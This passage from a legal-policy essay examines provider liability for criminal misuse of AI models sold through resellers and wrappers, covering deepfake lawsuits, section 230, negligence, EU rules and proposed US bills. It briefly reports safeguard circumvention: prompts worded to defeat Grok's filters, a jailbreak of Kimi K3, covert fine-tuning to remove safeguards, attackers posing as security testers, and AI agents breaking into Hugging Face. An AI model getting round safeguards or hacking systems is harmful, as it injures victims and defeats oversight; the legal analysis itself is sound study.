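xAI had filed no answer in court by April, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and it did not respond to reporters who asked about the July version. No judge appears to have ruled on the merits. The rulings in similar suits have been about where and when to hold the trial. In a class action over images that Grok posted on X, the company asked for a pause during related criminal proceedings and a transfer to Texas, where X's terms of service send disputes, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A judge refused both requests in what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. A New York judge had declined in July to halt the transfer of another woman's suit to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

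xAI argues that three of the four plaintiffs in the California class action accepted the terms by clicking a "Got it" button. The fourth is not alleged to use X at all. The victims of a wrapper will usually be in her position, because they never agreed to anything with the company behind the model.

In July xAI also sued one of its users, a South Carolina man facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he broke its terms by making abuse images and worded his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. According to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), this seems to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. The suit fits xAI's position that the wrongdoer is the person who types the prompt. It may also help the company's opponents, who will ask how good the safeguards were if one man could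 get around them by wording his prompts carefully. xAI could not easily bring the same suit against a wrapper's customers, because their contract is with the wrapper.

Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over sexualized images on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general says that xAI and X told consumers they were protected from abuse when they were not, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to Barmann (2026), *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. The company replied that making such images is a serious crime and that the individuals who do it should be prosecuted.

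A state that alleges deception does not have to trace any particular image to the company's carelessness, so a criminal's intervening act matters less. But the theory covers only what the company told the public, so a provider that made no promises about its resellers' apps would face little risk from it.

### Section 230 and who made the picture

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post. The protection can also defeat claims of deception. A California judge used it to dismiss a suit alleging that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe when it was full of cryptocurrency scams, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering'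 App Scams, For Now*. Defendants will probably cite that decision against Virginia and Oregon.

The protection does not cover material that the service is responsible for creating, "in whole or in part". Google plainly did not create the scam apps, but Grok's pictures are a harder case. Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that it was undecided whether a generative model creates its output or just hosts other people's content. Miller (2026) described the Tennessee suit as a possible test in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

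xAI could say that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea, and that Grok is a neutral tool which does the same for everybody. The plaintiffs would say that the user wrote one sentence and the model drew the body. They seem to have the better of this. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Here the unlawful part is the nudity, and it was not in the photograph. Justice Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that text a machine composes would fall outside section 230, but a judge's remark at a hearing binds no one. The provider's position improves as the user supplies more of the harm. If a man dictates a libel and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the libel is his.

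The owner of a wrapper may have a better section 230 defence than the model's provider, unless he wrote instructions telling the model to undress people. He can argue that the picture came from another company's model, so he only passed on someone else's content.

Section 230 does not protect companies from federal prosecution, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain civil suits over sex trafficking, which may be one reason the Tennessee plaintiffs included a trafficking claim. But the same appeals court read this exception narrowly in *Does v. Reddit* (2022), requiring the website itself to have knowingly taken part in the trafficking. The court also let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), after three young men died in a car crash. Their complaint was about the feature and did not depend on anyone's message. Claims of defective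 design therefore have a good chance of getting past section 230, and they are the most likely to work against an open-weight developer such as Stability AI.

### Negligence with a criminal in between

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her harm. Defendants have long argued that a criminal's deliberate choice breaks the chain of causation between their carelessness and the injury. This argument fails if the crime was the danger that made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on the pavement cannot avoid liability by arguing that a burglar chose to use them.

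Courts are more reluctant to impose liability when the defendant sells to the public and the victims could be anyone. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns accused manufacturers of careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty, partly because guns passed through distributors, dealers and often thieves before reaching a killer. But the court noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that particular groups of dealers supplied a disproportionate share of the illegal market. A model provider with records linking most complaints to a dozen resellers is in a worse position than those gun makers were.

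Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, is a leading defender of negligence as a standard for model developers. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, he, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue that existing law already exposes developers to liability if they take too little care, including when other people misuse their models. Developers considerably increase that risk if they neglect the safety practices of leading companies, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses. They concede that states may differ widely in how they treat misuse by third parties. One advantage of negligence is that nobody has to list the required precautions in advance. If someone invents a much better filter in 2027, a developer who ignores it in 2028 may be negligent without any new statute.

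Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has the best objection. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a developer can take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. Juries tend to ask whether the developer skipped a particular test, and are much less likely to ask whether it should have released the model at all. He would make developers strictly liable for some harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

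Weil's objection is strong for accidents that nobody knows how to prevent. It is weaker for resold models, where the missing precaution is often ordinary, such as finding out who the reseller is or reading complaints. But it is hard to prove that the precaution would have helped.

### What vetting is worth

Learned Hand, who reversed the sugar dealer's conviction in *Falcone*, also wrote the best-known test for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he held that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size.

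Suppose a provider sells access to an image model through resellers, and checking each one's identity and business costs $1,000. One reseller in a hundred is really selling an undressing tool, and each such tool does $300,000 of harm a year. The check catches half of them. Half of those caught give up, and the rest move to a rival's model and do the same harm there. Each check therefore has one chance in 400 of preventing $300,000 of harm, which makes it worth $750. Since that is less than the check costs, the provider is not careless if it skips it.

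Now suppose that 40 of the resellers have no registered company and pay in cryptocurrency, and that these 40 include both of the resellers the checks would catch. Checking only those 40 costs $40,000 and still prevents $300,000 of harm. Each check now prevents an average of $7,500 of harm, so a provider that skips these checks is careless.

The figures also change if every provider checks. A rejected reseller then has nowhere to go, so each of the 400 checks is worth $1,500 and becomes worth doing. Each company can therefore be careful enough when judged alone while the industry as a whole is careless. Hand had faced a similar problem in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, in which tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but he held that a whole industry could lag behind what care required.

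An individual victim may still lose. If one of those two resellers harmed her, the check would have caught him, but there was an even chance that he would have switched to a rival's model and harmed her anyway. She has to show that the check would probably have prevented the harm, and an even chance is not enough. Her lawyers would look for evidence that he depended on this model, for instance because rivals' models refused his requests.

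### Handing a tool to the wrong person

Negligent entrustment is a narrower claim against someone who supplies a thing to a person he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The textbook case is lending a car to a drunk, but in some states the claim also covers sales. In 2012 a Missouri mother phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell another gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim to go ahead in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016).

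The claim depends on what the supplier knew about one particular customer. It would be of little use against a provider that had only estimated that 1 per cent of its accounts belonged to fraudsters. But once a bank has sent the provider forty phishing emails and named the account behind them, the provider's position is much like the gun shop's. Unlike an accomplice, the provider need not have intended the fraud.

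The doctrine fits resale awkwardly because the provider supplies the model to the reseller, who then supplies it to the criminal. The victim would have to show that the provider had reason to distrust the reseller. A court might also refuse to extend the doctrine, which developed around physical objects, to an account on a server. Even so, the reasons for the rule seem to apply more strongly to a provider, which can still close the account, than to a shop that has already sold the gun.

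### Defective models and defective apps

Under the test many states use, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. The Tennessee plaintiffs say such a design was already on the market, because xAI's main competitors did not let their image tools make sexual pictures. They also quote Musk defending Grok's "spicy mode" in 2025 by comparing it to VHS's victory over Betamax, apparently meaning that VHS won because it had more pornography. If a jury accepted the plaintiffs' reading of that remark, xAI would have difficulty arguing that the missing filter was an oversight.

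American product liability law developed for things like cars and ladders, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a defective-design claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She also let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. The ruling came early in the case, before any of the allegations had been proved, and the parties later agreed to settle.

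The maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. A provider that only sells access to its model could therefore blame the wrapper's design, but not if its engineers helped build the wrapper. The rule does not protect the supplier if the component itself is defective, and plaintiffs will argue that a model that will digitally undress a child in a photograph is defective whatever app surrounds it. If the wrapper's owner has removed the model's safeguards, the provider can argue that the product that caused the harm is not the one it sold.

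### Losses that are only money

Victims of phishing and ransomware mostly lose money, and American negligence law makes those losses hard to recover. Under the economic loss rule, a careless defendant generally does not have to pay for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. After hackers stole card numbers from Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, banks sued it for the cost of replacing cards and refunding customers. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2018.

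If a wrapper writes an email that tricks a small firm into paying $80,000 to a thief, the firm is in much the same position as the banks. Statutes and contracts can allow recovery of financial losses, but the firm has no contract with the provider. The rule therefore protects providers better than section 230 does in fraud cases, the most common kind of AI-assisted crime. It doesn't apply when a hospital patient dies because ransomware shut down the ward, since death is a physical injury, and courts differ on whether wiped data counts as damaged property. It also doesn't protect providers when a victim is distressed by a sexual image, although claims for emotional distress have limits of their own.

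### Dividing one award

Suppose a careless but honest company runs a photo app on a provider's hosted model, and someone uses the app to make nude images of a teacher. She sues both companies and wins $200,000 for lost wages and treatment and $300,000 for distress. The jury puts 80 per cent of the fault on the app company and 20 per cent on the provider. (A real jury would probably also blame the user, which would reduce both shares.) The app company then goes bankrupt.

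The teacher can collect $100,000 from the provider in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and the whole $500,000 in a state that keeps full joint liability. In California, the provider would owe all $200,000 of the financial loss but only a fifth of the $300,000 in damages for distress, for a total of $260,000. It could try to recover $160,000 of that from the app company, and its terms of service may well require the app company to reimburse it, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to pay much. So in some states a provider has good reason to care whether its resellers are solvent or insured.

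### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a hosted model that its provider substantially changes after that date may count as a new product. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

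American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the directive counts it as one whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption should cover a hobbyist who posts a model online, but it is less clear whether it covers a large company that gives its model away to attract business.

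The app company is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product, and the provider is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the app defective. A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product containing the component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer, which would cover most sellers of models stripped of their safeguards. If both companies are liable, the victim can claim full compensation from either, so the teacher could collect all of hers from the provider anywhere in the EU.

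A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage, but the victim must still show the defect. The drafters had in mind cases such as a hacker exploiting a security hole. It is harder to show a defect in a tool that simply does what a criminal asks, since courts judge safety by what the public is entitled to expect in foreseeable use. The AI Act's ban on systems sold without reasonable safeguards against sexual deepfakes could help victims here, because a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Victims can also ask for a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and judges can order companies to disclose evidence.

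Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property they use exclusively for professional purposes, or for data they use for professional purposes at all. The teacher would need a diagnosis, because an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster cannot claim under it because her loss is purely financial, and neither can a company whose files ransomware has locked. They would have to rely on each country's own negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

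## Duties to vet customers, watch for abuse and cut off access

Legislators can tell suppliers in advance how to deal with dangerous customers, and penalise a supplier that fails to do so even if nobody can connect the failure to a particular crime. Compensation, by contrast, comes only after the harm, and the victim first has to find someone who can pay. American banks have worked under such rules for decades, and must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring not to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts, but on that charge prosecutors did not have to prove that the bank wanted to help them.

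### Who makes a good gatekeeper

Legal scholars call a supplier with duties like these a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Kraakman's examples included accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire immigrants without permission to work. He thought such liability made sense only if ordinary penalties were failing to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers had too little reason of their own to act. The gatekeepers also had to be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers had.

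Cybercrime easily meets the first two conditions. The police cannot reach many attackers, and a supplier that closes a paying account loses the fee while other people get most of the benefit. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, from chaperones, who watch the people they have let in. A model provider acts as a bouncer when it checks a customer's identity and as a chaperone when it reviews the customer's requests.

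Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner applied similar reasoning to internet providers in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). They argued that providers should bear some liability when subscribers spread computer viruses, because virus writers are hard to catch and providers are well placed to notice the traffic and disconnect its source.

A provider that is liable for abuse of its service may turn away too many people. Suppose a volunteer runs a free advice website for tenants. She pays her internet provider $20 a month and would not pay more, although the site is worth $200 a month to its readers. If there is one chance in a thousand each month that hackers will hijack her connection and do $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $50 a month. A provider liable for that damage would drop her or charge more than she would pay, and her readers would lose $200 a month to spare other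 people an expected loss of $50. A student or small charity building on an AI model could lose access in the same way.

### Hosted and open-weight models as gates

The provider of a hosted model can see every request, but identifying the criminal ones is expensive. One provider estimated that 1 per cent of its 20,000 business accounts belonged to fraudsters. If its filter flagged 90 per cent of the fraudsters and 2 per cent of the honest customers, it would flag 180 fraudsters and 396 honest businesses. Closing every flagged account would hit more than twice as many honest customers as criminals, so the provider has to pay people to read the requests behind each alert. Most of what they read will come from innocent customers.

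People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, which is the strongest privacy objection to making model providers monitor their customers. American law requires online services to report child abuse images that they find, but does not require them to look. One advantage is that the searches remain voluntary. If the state required them, judges might treat them as government searches, which usually need a warrant, and exclude the evidence. Checking identities intrudes less than reading requests, but it shuts out people without identity documents, and a dissident may have good reason not to send a foreign company her passport.

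Customers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A customer can pay to fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. Williams and colleagues describe one study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and another in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. An identity check would not catch a customer who does this by accident, because nothing about her identity would raise concern.

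Stopping a customer is easier, at least for the provider, but closing an integrator's account can cut off thousands of honest users. The provider can instead ask the integrator to do some of the policing. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators who already require this of firms in other industries. The firms must reserve the right in their contracts to inspect third parties, and pressure or punish those that break the rules. The article warns that a badly designed scheme gives the enforcing firm broad, unaccountable authority. OpenAI offers a milder version, in which an integrator can attach a scrambled identifier for each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without closing the whole app. This works only if the integrator is honest. Owen, who sold phishing emails through BrightLetter, would have invented the identifiers.

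Kraakman's condition about the wrongdoer's alternatives is the hardest for AI companies to meet, because a criminal whom one provider rejects can try a rival or download a model. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the British security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and made it produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many models can write a convincing phishing email, so strict checks at one company would mostly move the fraudster elsewhere. But far fewer can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system, so a criminal whom their providers reject may have nowhere else to go. The case for vetting is therefore strongest for the most capable models.

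An open-weight developer can act as a gatekeeper only before release, when it can test how easily others could remove the safeguards and decide whether to publish at all. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules will need to require the original developers to reduce the risk from later modifications. They think rules for people who modify models may also be justified, but only where those people can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Broader rules would burden thousands of small firms and researchers, most of whom do nothing dangerous.

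*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for a broader responsibility. It points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to secure their plants, and suggests that AI companies should likewise answer for downstream misuse. The comparison suits a hosted model, which the provider can guard as an operator guards a reactor, but it suits an open-weight model only if the wrongful act is the decision to release it.

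Some critics would restrict open-weight models for this reason. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defenders and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts their argument. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

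### A rule for cloud companies

Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and often rents one. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators caught up with them.

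In January 2024 the department proposed that cloud companies keep a written programme for identifying customers, with records such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Violations would have carried the same penalties as breaking sanctions, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful ones.

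The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AI reporting requirement came from an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025, but Trump himself issued the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

The proposal covered only foreigners, but a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Honest customers would therefore have had to submit documents, and criminals would have submitted false ones, as the administrator of First VPN Service did when he rented servers. The requirement for resellers was the most useful part, because a company that deals only with middlemen, as MaxiDed's suppliers did, seldom knows who the final customers are. The rule concerned companies that rent out computing on which customers can run their own software, so it probably would not have applied to a company that sells only answers from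 its own AI model. It would have mattered more for open-weight models, because their developers never see the user.

### California's notice rule for deepfake pornography

California's AB 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is much narrower. It lets people sue over realistic sexual images made of them without consent, and covers anyone who knowingly helps. The law presumes that a company is knowingly helping if it provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, receives evidence of what the site is and does not stop within 30 days. Victims can claim up to $250,000 when the defendant acted with malice, and public prosecutors can also bring civil cases.

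The presumption solves the problem that defeated Sony in *Cox*, where notices alone could not prove intent. Under AB 621, one well-documented notice can require the supplier to explain why it carried on. Refusing to read its mail would do little to help a bulletproof host, because the presumption depends on whether it received the evidence.

The rule fits model providers well when a wrapper app does nothing but undress people in pictures. A provider that hosts the underlying model supplies a service the app needs for every picture, and it can close the app's account. But the law defines a deepfake pornography service by its primary purpose, so a general image tool such as Grok would not count as one. The law also does not clearly apply to the developer of a downloaded model, although it could apply to the cloud company whose machines the app uses to run that model.

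Notice rules can lead a supplier that fears a lawsuit to drop an innocent customer when a rival complains. That risk is small when the rules target nudify apps, since few lawful businesses look like one. It would be much larger if legislators extended the rules to fraud, where a supplier might have to judge whether an aggressive investment newsletter was a scam.

### Europe's rules on the value chain

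Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must still give that company the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the provider had made clear that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

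Article 25 applies only to high-risk systems, a category based mostly on a system's purpose in fields such as employment, policing and biometric identification. Phishing is not one of those purposes, so Article 25 would not apply to BrightLetter, even though Owen put his own name on someone else's model. The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes does reach some criminal wrappers, but it does not cover fraud.

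The act separately regulates general-purpose models. Their providers must document how they built a model and give information to the companies that build on it. Providers of open-weight models can skip much of the documentation, unless a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes a model has capabilities that create such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as Kierans and colleagues explain, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

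A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail about how providers can comply. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. The code focuses on large-scale dangers such as sophisticated cyberattacks, so a provider could follow it without ever looking for a small phishing service.

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but the Commission's AI Office expects very few to qualify, according to Williams and colleagues. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so small developers generally avoid a provider's duties, but so does someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model.

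Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would end access to a hosted model at once, but it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

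### Catastrophes in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

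New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As amended, the act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law requires a developer to vet customers or close accounts. A company could comply by publishing a plan that barely covers resellers, as long as it follows the plan. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. EvilTokens reached more than 12,000 inboxes, but through thousands of separate crimes, so a provider that helped such a service would probably have nothing to report.

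SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from its main duties, which is a fair answer to the complaint that safety laws crush small developers, but it also exempts nearly every repackager.

### Congress after the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on 30 September 2026 about attacks by AI agents. He argued that the makers of a recklessly designed product should pay for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described it as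 still planned.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. According to 葉, an agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if the operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

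Any company selling a leading model knows that the model can hack, so the bill's "should have known" wording, which comes from negligence law, hardly matters here. Developers' liability would therefore depend mainly on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A court could easily decide that checking who uses a powerful hacking agent is one, in which case the bill would impose a duty to vet customers without mentioning it. The most important question for a wrapper is whether "developer" means the company that built the agent, the company whose model runs inside it, or both, and the published outlines do not settle it.

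A bill about hacking would mostly not cover phishing, but resold models can do more than write emails. At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controlled the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Because the attacker was a person using an AI tool, the usual rules on accomplices would apply to whoever supplied the tool.

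Several Republican senators worried about falling behind China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The worry about China is a serious objection to rules that slow research, but checking the customers of a finished product slows sales instead. Its main disadvantage in the competition with China is that some customers may switch to Chinese models.

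Other proposals approach the problem differently:

- Senators have considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let an official check a company's precautions before anyone was hurt.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to an account published by Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported. A switch for a whole model is a poor tool against one bad reseller, because it cuts off everyone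 else as well.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Gabriel Weil has proposed for some risks.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for people they harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), has separate sections on developers and on deployers, the businesses that put a system to use.

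None of these proposals appears to have become law. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The cases on suppliers, however, show that existing law often leaves creators free of liability. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

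On 9 October the White House's AI task force nevertheless told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that refused. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, wants Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious injury.

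### What AI companies already do

AI companies have adopted many of these precautions without a law requiring them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to resell its services without its approval, and OpenAI forbids the sale of API keys. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. This rule resembles the Treasury's ownership rule for sanctions, and a company can evade either one by using a shell company.

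In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a reseller to open accounts in bulk. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme that lets people who verify their identity do more security work with its models. Two months later Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws. These measures screen users before giving them access, and they apply where a rejected criminal has the fewest alternatives.

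In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. They told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences, which it had no way to check. Account verification would at least have forced them to steal or invent a company's identity. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations and worked with the authorities.

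Bans can come too late to prevent harm, however. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, and had threatened to publish it. The company banned his accounts and shared technical details with the authorities, but only after he had taken the data.

Companies are more cautious about going to the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Before the shooting in British Columbia, it had banned the alleged perpetrator's account without calling the police. It later told the Canadian government that it would report such an account under its revised criteria. A threshold based on physical danger still leaves out someone like Owen. With a lower threshold, companies would report more criminals, but also novelists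 and people who make dark jokes, and a police visit does far more harm than a closed account.

Because all this is voluntary, a company can stop when checks start to drive customers away. Roll Call reported that in late September 2026 leading AI companies signed a White House commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding". Such promises may still have some legal effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already matter in negligence cases, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable. Once the largest providers check identities before selling access to a powerful hacking tool, a smaller provider will find it harder to call the check unreasonable, though a jury would also hear whether it could afford one.

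### When looking makes a company liable

A provider that never looks for criminals among its customers has much the same defence as CyberBunker's operators, that it did not know about specific crimes. If it does look, but leaves a flagged account open for a month because of a backlog or a hesitant manager, the flag becomes the best evidence against it.

Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting companies that look for abuse and act on it. Under EU law, hosts do not lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily search for illegal material, although it is unclear whether a model that writes its own answers counts as a host. American law protects banks from civil suits over the suspicious transactions they report. A similar rule could protect a model provider that reviews flagged accounts within a fixed time and closes the bad ones. But making reports the safest choice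 can produce too many of them. Banks filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

A legal duty to monitor also reduces the advantage of ignorance, because a company that did not monitor would be breaking the law even if it knew of no abuse. TD Bank could not defend its inadequate monitoring programme by arguing that the programme had detected little wrongdoing.

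Strict liability of the kind Trahan proposes goes further by making a provider pay for harm whether or not it knew of the misuse. Catching criminals early would reduce the compensation it owes, which would give it a reason to search as hard as the harm justifies, without a regulator telling it how. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to search, so it could reduce its liability only by making its models harder to misuse before release or by releasing fewer of them.
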